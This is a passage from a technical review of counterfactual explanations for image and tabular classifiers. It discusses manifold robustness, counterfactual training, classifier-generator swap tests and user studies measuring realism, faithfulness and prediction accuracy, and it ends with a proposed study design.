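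$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}.$$

The classifier is robust off the manifold if $\rho$ is close to zero. For very small Gaussian disturbances, $\rho$ provably equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. If the gradient has a component of 3 along the manifold and 4 perpendicular to it, $\rho$ is 16/25, or 0.64, and each step of a gradient search moves further away from the manifold than along it. When $\rho$ is near zero, the search can stay realistic without an outside model of the data, at least at first. The result holds only for small steps, so a long search can still leave the manifold where it curves, or stop in a region with few real examples.

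They also prove that the gradients of the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows the exact distribution of every class, involve only the signal, the part of the input that carries information about the class. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, this classifier ignores the background. So if a generator turns a cat into a dog and also redraws the lawn, the change to the lawn comes from the generator, not the classifier, however realistic the new lawn is.

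Ordinary training does not reliably produce gradients along the manifold. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) found that a network can classify new images well without such gradients, and that gradients became less aligned with the manifold as ordinary networks fitted their labels more closely. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered images correctly, improved alignment on every dataset tested.

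Too much robustness can make a classifier worse. Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness. Networks with too little were accurate but sensitive to changes off the manifold. Those with a moderate amount were still accurate, and their gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model, which stood in for the ideal classifier. Those with too much also stopped responding to realistic changes, and their accuracy fell sharply. Experiments support the claim that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, but there is no proof that it must.

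### Training the classifier for better explanations

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change the classifier so that explanations made from it become more realistic. During training, they repeatedly generate counterfactuals for a sample of the inputs and use them in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(f(x),y)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\big[\ell_{y^{+}}(x')-\ell_{y^{+}}(x^{+})\big]+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(f(x'_{\text{early}}),y)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R_{\ell}.$$

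Here $x'$ is a finished counterfactual and $x^{+}$ is a real example of the target class. The term in brackets lowers the target logit for the counterfactual and raises it for the real example. If the search has exploited an unrealistic feature, the classifier learns to rely less on that feature. As the counterfactuals become more like real examples, the two effects come closer to cancelling out.

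The third term uses $x'_{\text{early}}$, the input at an intermediate step of the search, when no feature has changed by more than a small limit. It trains the classifier to give this slightly altered input its original label, which amounts to adversarial training with examples that the search has already produced. $R_{\ell}$ penalises large logits to keep training stable.

This loss partly addresses the objection about shifted logits. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes the term in brackets by $g(x')-g(x^{+})$, so the shift now affects training.

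The team compared classifiers trained this way with ordinary networks on nine datasets, four of them synthetic, and generated the counterfactuals using ECCCo without its conformal term. The table gives the percentage reduction in two measures of implausibility, average distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A negative number means realism got worse. The last two columns show the share of counterfactuals that reached the target class.

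| Data | Reduction by distance | Reduction by MMD | Target reached, ordinary | Target reached, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 26.3% | 51.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Circles | 58.9% | 93.8% | 51% | 100% |
| Moons | 19.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | −1.9% | −27.7% | 98% | 86% |
| Adult (income) | 0.2% | 34.4% | 99% | 68% |
| California Housing | 10.7% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |
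| Credit card default | 10.1% | 50.4% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 24.8% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST | 6.4% | −70.3% | 100% | 100% |

The average reductions are 15.64% by distance and 25.29% by MMD. The MMD average is almost meaningless, because the MNIST figure has a standard error of 218 percentage points, which alone gives the average a standard error of about 24 points. The individual results are more informative. MMD clearly improved on six datasets and distance on seven. The paper's headline figure of up to 90% comes from the circles dataset. On the five real datasets, distance improved by 7.6% on average.

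The realism scores cover only counterfactuals that reached the target class. On the Adult data, the share that reached it dropped from 99% to 68%, so fewer counterfactuals may be both realistic and successful. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the new training removes easy, unrealistic routes to the target class and that longer searches would raise the success rate.

The classifiers also became much more resistant to adversarial changes and lost little ordinary accuracy, except on Give Me Some Credit. However, ordinary networks are an easy baseline to beat. Tests that removed parts of the loss showed that the bracketed term, which resembles the training of a joint energy model, accounted for most of the gains in realism.

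Using ECCCo to generate counterfactuals during training gave the best results. REVISE often brought smaller improvements and was more likely to make realism worse. A likely reason is that REVISE's autoencoder keeps the counterfactuals realistic whatever the classifier has learned, so they contain few of the classifier's mistakes for training to correct.

Developers who can still change the classifier can use counterfactual training. The team also found improvements when they used it only for the second half of training, so it may help refine an existing network. But it produces a new classifier, whose explanations do not account for the old one's decisions. If a bank has already used a model to reject applicants, for example, an auditor has to explain that model.

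### Swapping the classifier and the generator

To find out how much of an explanation comes from the generator, a tester can replace the classifier while keeping the generator the same, and then do the reverse:

1. Generate counterfactuals for a fixed set of inputs with the original classifier. Repeat this with several random seeds to see how much the changes vary by chance.
2. Replace the classifier with one that relies on a different, known feature, and generate again from the same inputs and seeds.
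3. Do the same with a classifier trained on shuffled labels, which can make confident predictions but has learned no real features of the classes.
4. Restore the original classifier and replace the generator, for instance an autoencoder with a diffusion model, and include a search that uses no model of the data.
5. Compare the changes $x'-x$ instead of the finished images, which mostly resemble their originals whatever the method does.

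A classifier with random weights can replace the one trained on shuffled labels, but its output may vary so little that no search reaches the threshold. The search should fail in that case. If the generator still produces a convincing member of the target class, the features of that class come from the generator rather than the classifier. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work in which many methods of explaining individual predictions failed tests of this kind.

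Some generators, such as those of Singla and colleagues and of Bechtoldt and Bender, learn from the classifier's outputs. The tester has to retrain such a generator for each classifier, using the same data and settings, because otherwise it will still reflect the old classifier.

Suppose the counterfactuals for "old" usually include wrinkles. The table shows how to interpret the combined results.

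| After replacing the classifier | After replacing the generator | Probable source of the wrinkles |
|---|---|---|
| They disappear | They remain | The original classifier responds to wrinkles |
| They remain | They disappear | The generator adds them by itself |
| They remain | They remain | All the models may have learned the same correlation from the data |
| They disappear | They disappear | The classifier may respond to wrinkles, but only the first generator produces them |

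If the wrinkles remain in both tests, the tester still can't tell whether the classifier uses them, because any generator trained on the same photographs will tend to add wrinkles along with grey hair. A generator trained on faces in which the two features occur independently can separate them. The tester can also restore the original smooth skin in the finished counterfactual, keep the grey hair, and query the classifier again. If the probability of "old" barely changes, the wrinkles were unnecessary for this decision. The classifier may still respond to wrinkles when the hair is dark, so the tester should also test the wrinkles without the grey hair.

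The California Housing results come from a partial version of the classifier swap. When joint energy models replaced the ordinary networks, REVISE's implausibility barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.59, while ECCCo's fell from 1.94 to 0.69. On Give Me Some Credit, REVISE stayed at 0.63 and ECCCo fell from 2.13 to 0.78. REVISE's realism therefore seems to come mostly from its autoencoder. This does not prove that its explanations ignore the classifier, because individual explanations could differ between classifiers even if their average realism stays the same.

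Singla and colleagues' smile experiment gives clearer evidence that a generator's changes can reflect the classifier. Requests for "not smiling" changed the apparent gender far more often with the biased classifier than with the balanced one. If the changes had come only from the generator, the apparent gender would have changed about equally often with both classifiers.

### Using an unrealistic explanation

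An unrealistic explanation is useful if the classifier may receive unrealistic inputs, or if the explanation points to a rule that also affects realistic ones. Someone testing a content filter needs to know which strange patterns get past it, because attackers can use them. A developer looking for faults also has good reason to examine odd results, as Wang and Shen's House-X example showed. But a rejected loan applicant gains nothing from being shown a combination of income and debts that no real person could have.

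An ordinary classifier can predict well even when its logits imply an absurd distribution, so an odd image from ECCCo is not enough reason to reject it. The developer can test the suspicious feature by adding it to real inputs, as Wang and Shen did with their false motifs. Suppose an explanation of an X-ray classifier contains a bright patch in one corner. If adding the patch to real scans changes many diagnoses, the hospital should stop relying on the classifier until someone fixes it. If the patch has no effect on real scans, a radiologist can disregard it, although the developer may still want to know why the classifier responds to it elsewhere.

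## What human judgement can and cannot test

A study can show a radiologist a generated X-ray and ask whether it looks like a real scan, whether it makes sense as an explanation, and what the classifier will do with the next patient's scan. Many studies merge these questions into one rating of "quality", but the answers are relevant to different requirements.

| Question | What the answer measures | What it leaves open |
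|---|---|---|
| Does this look like a real example? | Data realism, as far as the viewer can see it | Whether the classifier responds to it as claimed |
| Does the explanation make sense? | Human plausibility | Data realism and faithfulness |
| What will the classifier do with this new input? | How much people have learned about the classifier | Whether they learned its actual rule or another rule that usually gives the same answers |

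None of these questions measures classifier agreement, which only takes a query to the classifier.

### Does it look real?

A strict way to test whether counterfactuals look realistic is to have people pick them out from real images. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a test in which ophthalmologists and AI experts saw three retinal images, two real and one counterfactual, for up to 20 seconds and had to pick the counterfactual. All three images belonged to the same class, so participants compared each counterfactual with real images of its target class, not with retinal images in general.

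Someone who can't tell the difference will still be right a third of the time. If a person really spots a share $s$ of the fakes and guesses on the rest, the expected share of correct answers is

$$c=s+\frac{1-s}{3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{3c-1}{2}.$$

A score of 60% therefore means that the person spotted about 40% of the fakes.

When people rate how real generated examples look, they should also rate real examples as a baseline. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, a study of explanations for programs that play video games, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate frames of Space Invaders from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged only 4.97, frames from the full generator 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down generator 1.93. The difference between real frames and those from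 the full generator was not statistically significant, but that does not show that people found them equally real.

An imperceptible adversarial change will pass any test of whether an image looks real, but asking people which class the image belongs to would expose it. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) asked 34 people both to tell generated images from real ones and to judge whether the true class had stayed the same. The study's purpose was to find classifier errors, so a cat that the classifier labelled a dog was supposed to still look like a cat. If a counterfactual is instead meant to resemble its target class, viewers should report that the class has changed.

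### Why approval is not evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. In their reoffending example, they consider a convincing but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome for the judge. An unconvincing one would at least give the judge a reason to hesitate.

One argument against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful is that they have nothing to compare it with unless they already know how the model reasons, in which case they would not need the explanation. Explanations written by people cannot serve as an answer key either, because they describe how the model ought to decide, and a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. A system trained to imitate such explanations will learn to be convincing, but nothing ensures that its output describes how the model reasons.

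They extend the argument to studies that measure how well people perform a task with the help of explanations. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, so their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

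One reply is that an explanation nobody can use fails its purpose, however accurate it is. A printout of a network's weights is completely accurate but useless to a loan applicant. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) require an explanation both to make sense to its user and to reflect the model. This makes comprehensibility a further requirement, but a user's approval of an explanation is still not evidence that it is faithful to the model.

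People can use an explanation without judging it. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a test in which people predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation. Their predictions are scored against the model's actual output, so their opinions of the explanation don't count towards the score. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats success at such predictions as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model.

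Dasgupta and colleagues supply a way to connect the two. They call an explanation system consistent if inputs with the same explanation also get the same predicted class. Their measure of consistency, $m^c$, equals the accuracy of a guesser who sees only the explanation and picks each class as often as it occurs with that explanation. They prove that this guesser makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible one. People cannot beat the best possible guesser, so if they see only the explanations and mispredict a share $h$ of the classifier's decisions, then

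$$m^c\ge 1-2h.$$

An error rate of 10% implies a consistency of at least 80%, apart from sampling error. But consistency is easy to achieve, since a caption that only repeated the predicted class would reach 100%. A prediction test is informative about the classifier's rule only if people have to apply what they learned to inputs without explanations.

### Do automated scores track people's ratings?

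If automated scores predicted people's ratings, developers could skip the user study, at least for measuring human plausibility. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do on three tabular datasets: mushrooms (edible or poisonous), obesity levels (seven classes) and heart disease (present or absent). They generated counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype-guided method, which succeeded for fewer than half of the test cases overall, and selected 85 of the successful ones with a wide spread of scores.

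Each of the 167 participants, recruited online, rated 12 counterfactuals. They saw the original row beside the altered one, with the changes highlighted, and answered five questions about whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The five answers were mostly correlated, with a single underlying factor accounting for 74.1% of their variation, so Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into a combined score. The questions all seem to have measured general approval, and none tested whether people could tell the altered row from a real one or predict the classifier's output.

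They compared the ratings with seven automated metrics:

- **Sparsity:** the number of features changed.
- **Proximity:** the total size of the changes.
- **Closeness:** the average distance to the five nearest training examples.
- **Diversity:** how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- **Oracle score:** the explained classifier's probability for the target class, multiplied by that of a second classifier.
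- **Trust score:** the distance to the nearest other class, divided by the distance to the predicted class.
- **Completeness:** how much of the total importance of the five most influential features belongs to features that changed.

| Data | Counterfactuals | Correlations with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 85 | 0.307 between trust score and the combined score; between −0.1 and 0.1 for the other six metrics |
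| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64 for several metrics, including sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness, with detail, satisfaction and the combined score |
| Obesity | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52 for diversity, trust score and completeness with several ratings, including plausibility and satisfaction |
| Heart disease | 25 | Weak and not significant for every metric |

A correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the combined score. Diversity correlated negatively with ratings on the mushroom data and positively on the obesity data, so a developer could not apply a rule from one dataset to the other. Some of the individual correlations may also be due to chance. Seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets make 126 correlations, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if no metric were related to any rating.

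The direction of these correlations is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), and the paper does not mention reversing it. Liedeker and colleagues read the negative mushroom correlations as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is right only if higher numbers mean better ratings. On the printed scale, these correlations would mean that people preferred larger changes, and the trust score's correlation of 0.307 would mean that they disliked counterfactuals close to the target class. The average for "understandable" was 1.87, which is good on the printed scale but poor on a reversed one. Reversing the scale would not change the strength of the correlations.

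Combining the metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. The team tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model and measured $R^2$ on counterfactuals held out from training. $R^2$ is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average rating, and negative for one that does worse. It averaged −1.253 for linear regression and −0.474 for random forests, the best of the five. The paper gives details for one case, in which random forests predicted satisfaction on the heart data. The average there was 0.067, and the best combination, of three metrics, reached 0.331, though picking the best of 127 results inflates that figure. Using more than three or four metrics made the predictions worse.

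Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the metrics do not complement one another, but their sample is too small to establish this. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals, extra predictors can make a model worse even if they carry useful information. The small sample also makes individual correlations harder to detect. With 30 counterfactuals, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but it would miss a correlation of 0.3 about two times in three. For the 25 heart-disease cases, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 was about 73%. Individual raters also agreed little with one another, and noisy ratings weaken any correlation.

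The results therefore rule out a metric that closely tracks approval on all three datasets, but not a moderately useful one. They come from a single generator, only tabular data, and a general online sample. People may notice flaws in an image that they would miss in a row of numbers, and a cardiologist may rate the heart-disease cases differently. Weak correlations with approval do not discredit the metrics as measures of data realism, because approval does not measure realism, but the metrics also agree poorly with one another.

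### Realistic to a computer, natural to a person

Researchers can also learn what people consider natural by having them make the counterfactuals. Delaney and colleagues showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misread (*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, 2022). The students knew the wrong label and the right one, and edited each image to help the network label it correctly. The team then ran four automated methods on the same digits, including the 2017 formulation, the prototype-guided method and REVISE.

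The students made larger changes than three of the four automated methods, and their results looked like complete, typical digits. The fourth method, REVISE, made changes about as large as the students' or larger. The half of the students who were told to make the smallest possible change changed less than the other half, but still more than the automated methods that aim for small edits. In a small pilot with sketches of objects, people turned a "mushroom" back into a helicopter by adding rotor blades, while the automated methods altered scattered pixels.

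Delaney and colleagues conclude that the human versions are more representative of the target class, but their measures give mixed results. When parts of the network were switched off at random, the average score for the target class was 0.94 for the human digits and at most 0.66 for the automated ones. But on a local outlier score, where higher is better, REVISE reached 0.32 and the human digits only 0.06. The team also averaged all the students' drawings of each digit into one image before scoring it, which favours the students because an average of 42 drawings is likely to be smoother and more typical than any one of them.

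The students had no information about what the network relied on, so their drawings show what people think a five looks like, not what the network treats as one.

Realistic counterfactuals are not always the most helpful. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), players of an online game fed aliens a mixture of five plants, and a decision tree determined how fast the pack grew. After every second round, players saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the smallest change that would have worked, while the other saw only combinations present in the training data, which guaranteed realism in the computational sense.

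The researchers expected realistic counterfactuals to help more, but the 40 players shown the smallest changes ended with larger packs than the 34 shown realistic ones. By the twelfth and last round, the difference was 1.1 standard deviations. Even so, the two groups gave the feedback similar ratings for helpfulness and usability. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual natural when it is close to what they did, and the realistic ones were further away. They also point out that nobody has prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so realism had little to offer these players. A doctor, by contrast, has the knowledge to recognise an impossible combination of symptoms.

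The result also depends on what counts as learning. Neither group was better than the other at identifying the relevant plants, though only the players who saw realistic examples beat chance. Seeing the smallest changes may have helped the other group improve their next choice without teaching them the rule.

### Predicting the classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test of whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions on new inputs. Participants study 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then predict its output for new cases. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations added and predict the new cases again. The change in accuracy estimates the effect of the explanations. The classifier is wrong on half the cases, so a participant who always gives the true label scores 50%.

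One study tested five explanation methods on film reviews and income data with 32 students. One method showed the steps from an input to an edited version on the other side of the decision boundary, much like a counterfactual. Across the tests on original and edited inputs, students' accuracy with this method rose by 5.3 percentage points on the income data and fell by 1.9 on the reviews. The margins of error were 10.1 and 13.3 points, so neither result shows a clear effect. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict their accuracy. On the reviews, a rating one point higher went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. The second round also gave students another look at the same examples, which could have improved their predictions without any explanation.

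Studies of generated images have produced mixed results. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) divided 131 people into four groups and asked them to predict how a classifier would label eight images of ankle boots and sneakers, half of which it had misclassified. One group saw no explanations, one saw counterfactuals made with a GAN, one saw "alterfactuals" (images changed as much as possible without changing the classifier's decision), and one saw both kinds.

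| Comparison of prediction accuracy | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals against no explanation | 0.28 | 0.258 |
| Alterfactuals against no explanation | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| Both against no explanation | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Alterfactuals against counterfactuals | 0.51 | 0.042 |
| Both against counterfactuals | 0.69 | 0.006 |

Satisfaction was almost identical in the three groups that saw explanations, at 3.54, 3.65 and 3.58 out of 5, so people who gained little were about as satisfied as those who gained a lot. Counterfactuals may still be useful despite their small gain, because a study with 33 people per group can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The advantage of alterfactuals over counterfactuals is also tentative, since a p-value of 0.042 would not remain significant after correction for the number of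 comparisons.

In *GANterfactual* (2022), some of the same researchers found a much larger benefit. They asked 118 people, almost none with medical experience, to predict a pneumonia classifier's decisions on 12 X-rays. Those who saw counterfactuals outperformed those who saw either of two kinds of heatmap by about 1.5 standard deviations. But participants could look at the explanation while predicting, and with only two classes, a counterfactual reveals the decision. If the lungs become cloudier in the altered image, the classifier must have classified the original as healthy. Heatmaps don't reveal the decision in this way, and the study had no group without explanations. People who saw one kind of heatmap trusted the classifier about as much as those who saw counterfactuals, even though they predicted its decisions far less accurately.

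A test with a known answer avoids the problem. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues generated pictures of two block-shaped animals that differ in the position of their legs, and made colour a clue to the class whenever the legs were ambiguous. They altered one attribute at a time to measure what their classifier relied on. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, and changing the colour flipped 7.1%. The 240 participants had to say which attributes mattered to the classifier.

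Counterfactuals did about as well overall as a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output, although they helped people identify some attributes more accurately. Concept-based explanations did worse than the grid. The counterfactuals came from running the classifier itself backwards, so they could not reflect what a separate generator had learned about the animals. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues also found that people would approve a model for deployment even when they knew it was biased, which is a good reason not to use approval as the test.

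Olson and colleagues used a deliberately flawed model instead. They trained one Space Invaders program normally and another with its own ship hidden from the input, and chose the two so that neither scores nor videos of play revealed the fault. People identified the faulty program significantly more often after seeing counterfactual frames, both in the group of 30 shown generated frames and in the group of 30 shown the nearest real frames. The generated frames were therefore useful despite their imperfect realism.

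A person can predict a classifier's output accurately from a wrong explanation. Suppose a classifier judges age by grey hair, but its explanations emphasise wrinkles. If the two features agree in 95% of photographs, a person who looks only at wrinkles will predict its output correctly 95% of the time. The error shows only on faces where the features conflict, such as a young person with grey hair and no wrinkles. Poor predictions do not prove that an explanation is wrong either, because a faithful explanation may be hard to read.

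### A study protocol

The following design gives a separate answer to each of the three questions. The example is a smile classifier, but the design works for any two-class task with inputs people can interpret.

1. **Prepare an altered classifier.** Train a second classifier on data in which a corner tag predicts smiling, and confirm on edited photographs that it follows the tag. Generate explanations of both classifiers with the same method and settings, retraining the generator if it learns from classifier outputs. Draw the explanations at random from those that flip the decision, and report the flip rate. Choosing the best-looking ones would bias every later result.
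2. **Test realism.** Mix generated images with real ones of the same class and hide the classifier's outputs. Ask one set of participants to identify the generated images and to name the class each image belongs to. Use specialists if the data are specialised.
3. **Teach three groups about the original classifier.** Give new participants the same real photographs with the original classifier's predictions. The first group also sees its explanations, the second sees explanations of the altered classifier under the same description, and the third sees an equal number of extra photographs with predictions. Allow everyone the same time, and tell the second group about the substitution afterwards.
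4. **Test prediction.** Show new photographs without explanations, classifier outputs or feedback, and ask what the classifier will decide. Balance them so that the classifier is right on half. Include photographs on which the two classifiers disagree, such as a smile without a tag and a tag without a smile.
5. **Ask for approval last.** Have each participant rate how convincing and satisfying the explanations were. Report these ratings separately from prediction accuracy, and never average the two.

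If the first group predicts better than both others, the explanations conveyed something specific to the original classifier. If the first two groups do equally well and both beat the third, people probably learned about smiles in general from the generated images. On photographs where the classifiers disagree, anyone who learned the altered classifier's rule will be wrong, so accuracy well below 50% in the second group would show that the explanations changed what people believed. If the first group does no better than the third, the explanations may be unfaithful or just unclear, and swapping the classifier and the generator can help tell which.

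Approval needs the same comparison. If participants like both sets of explanations equally, their approval cannot be used to distinguish the two classifiers. High approval for the altered classifier's explanations would be a warning sign, because a faithful explanation should make people wonder why that classifier uses a corner tag to decide whether someone is smiling.

A study needs about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in prediction accuracy. It would need about 200 per group to detect an effect as small as the 0.28 that Mertes and colleagues measured for counterfactuals.
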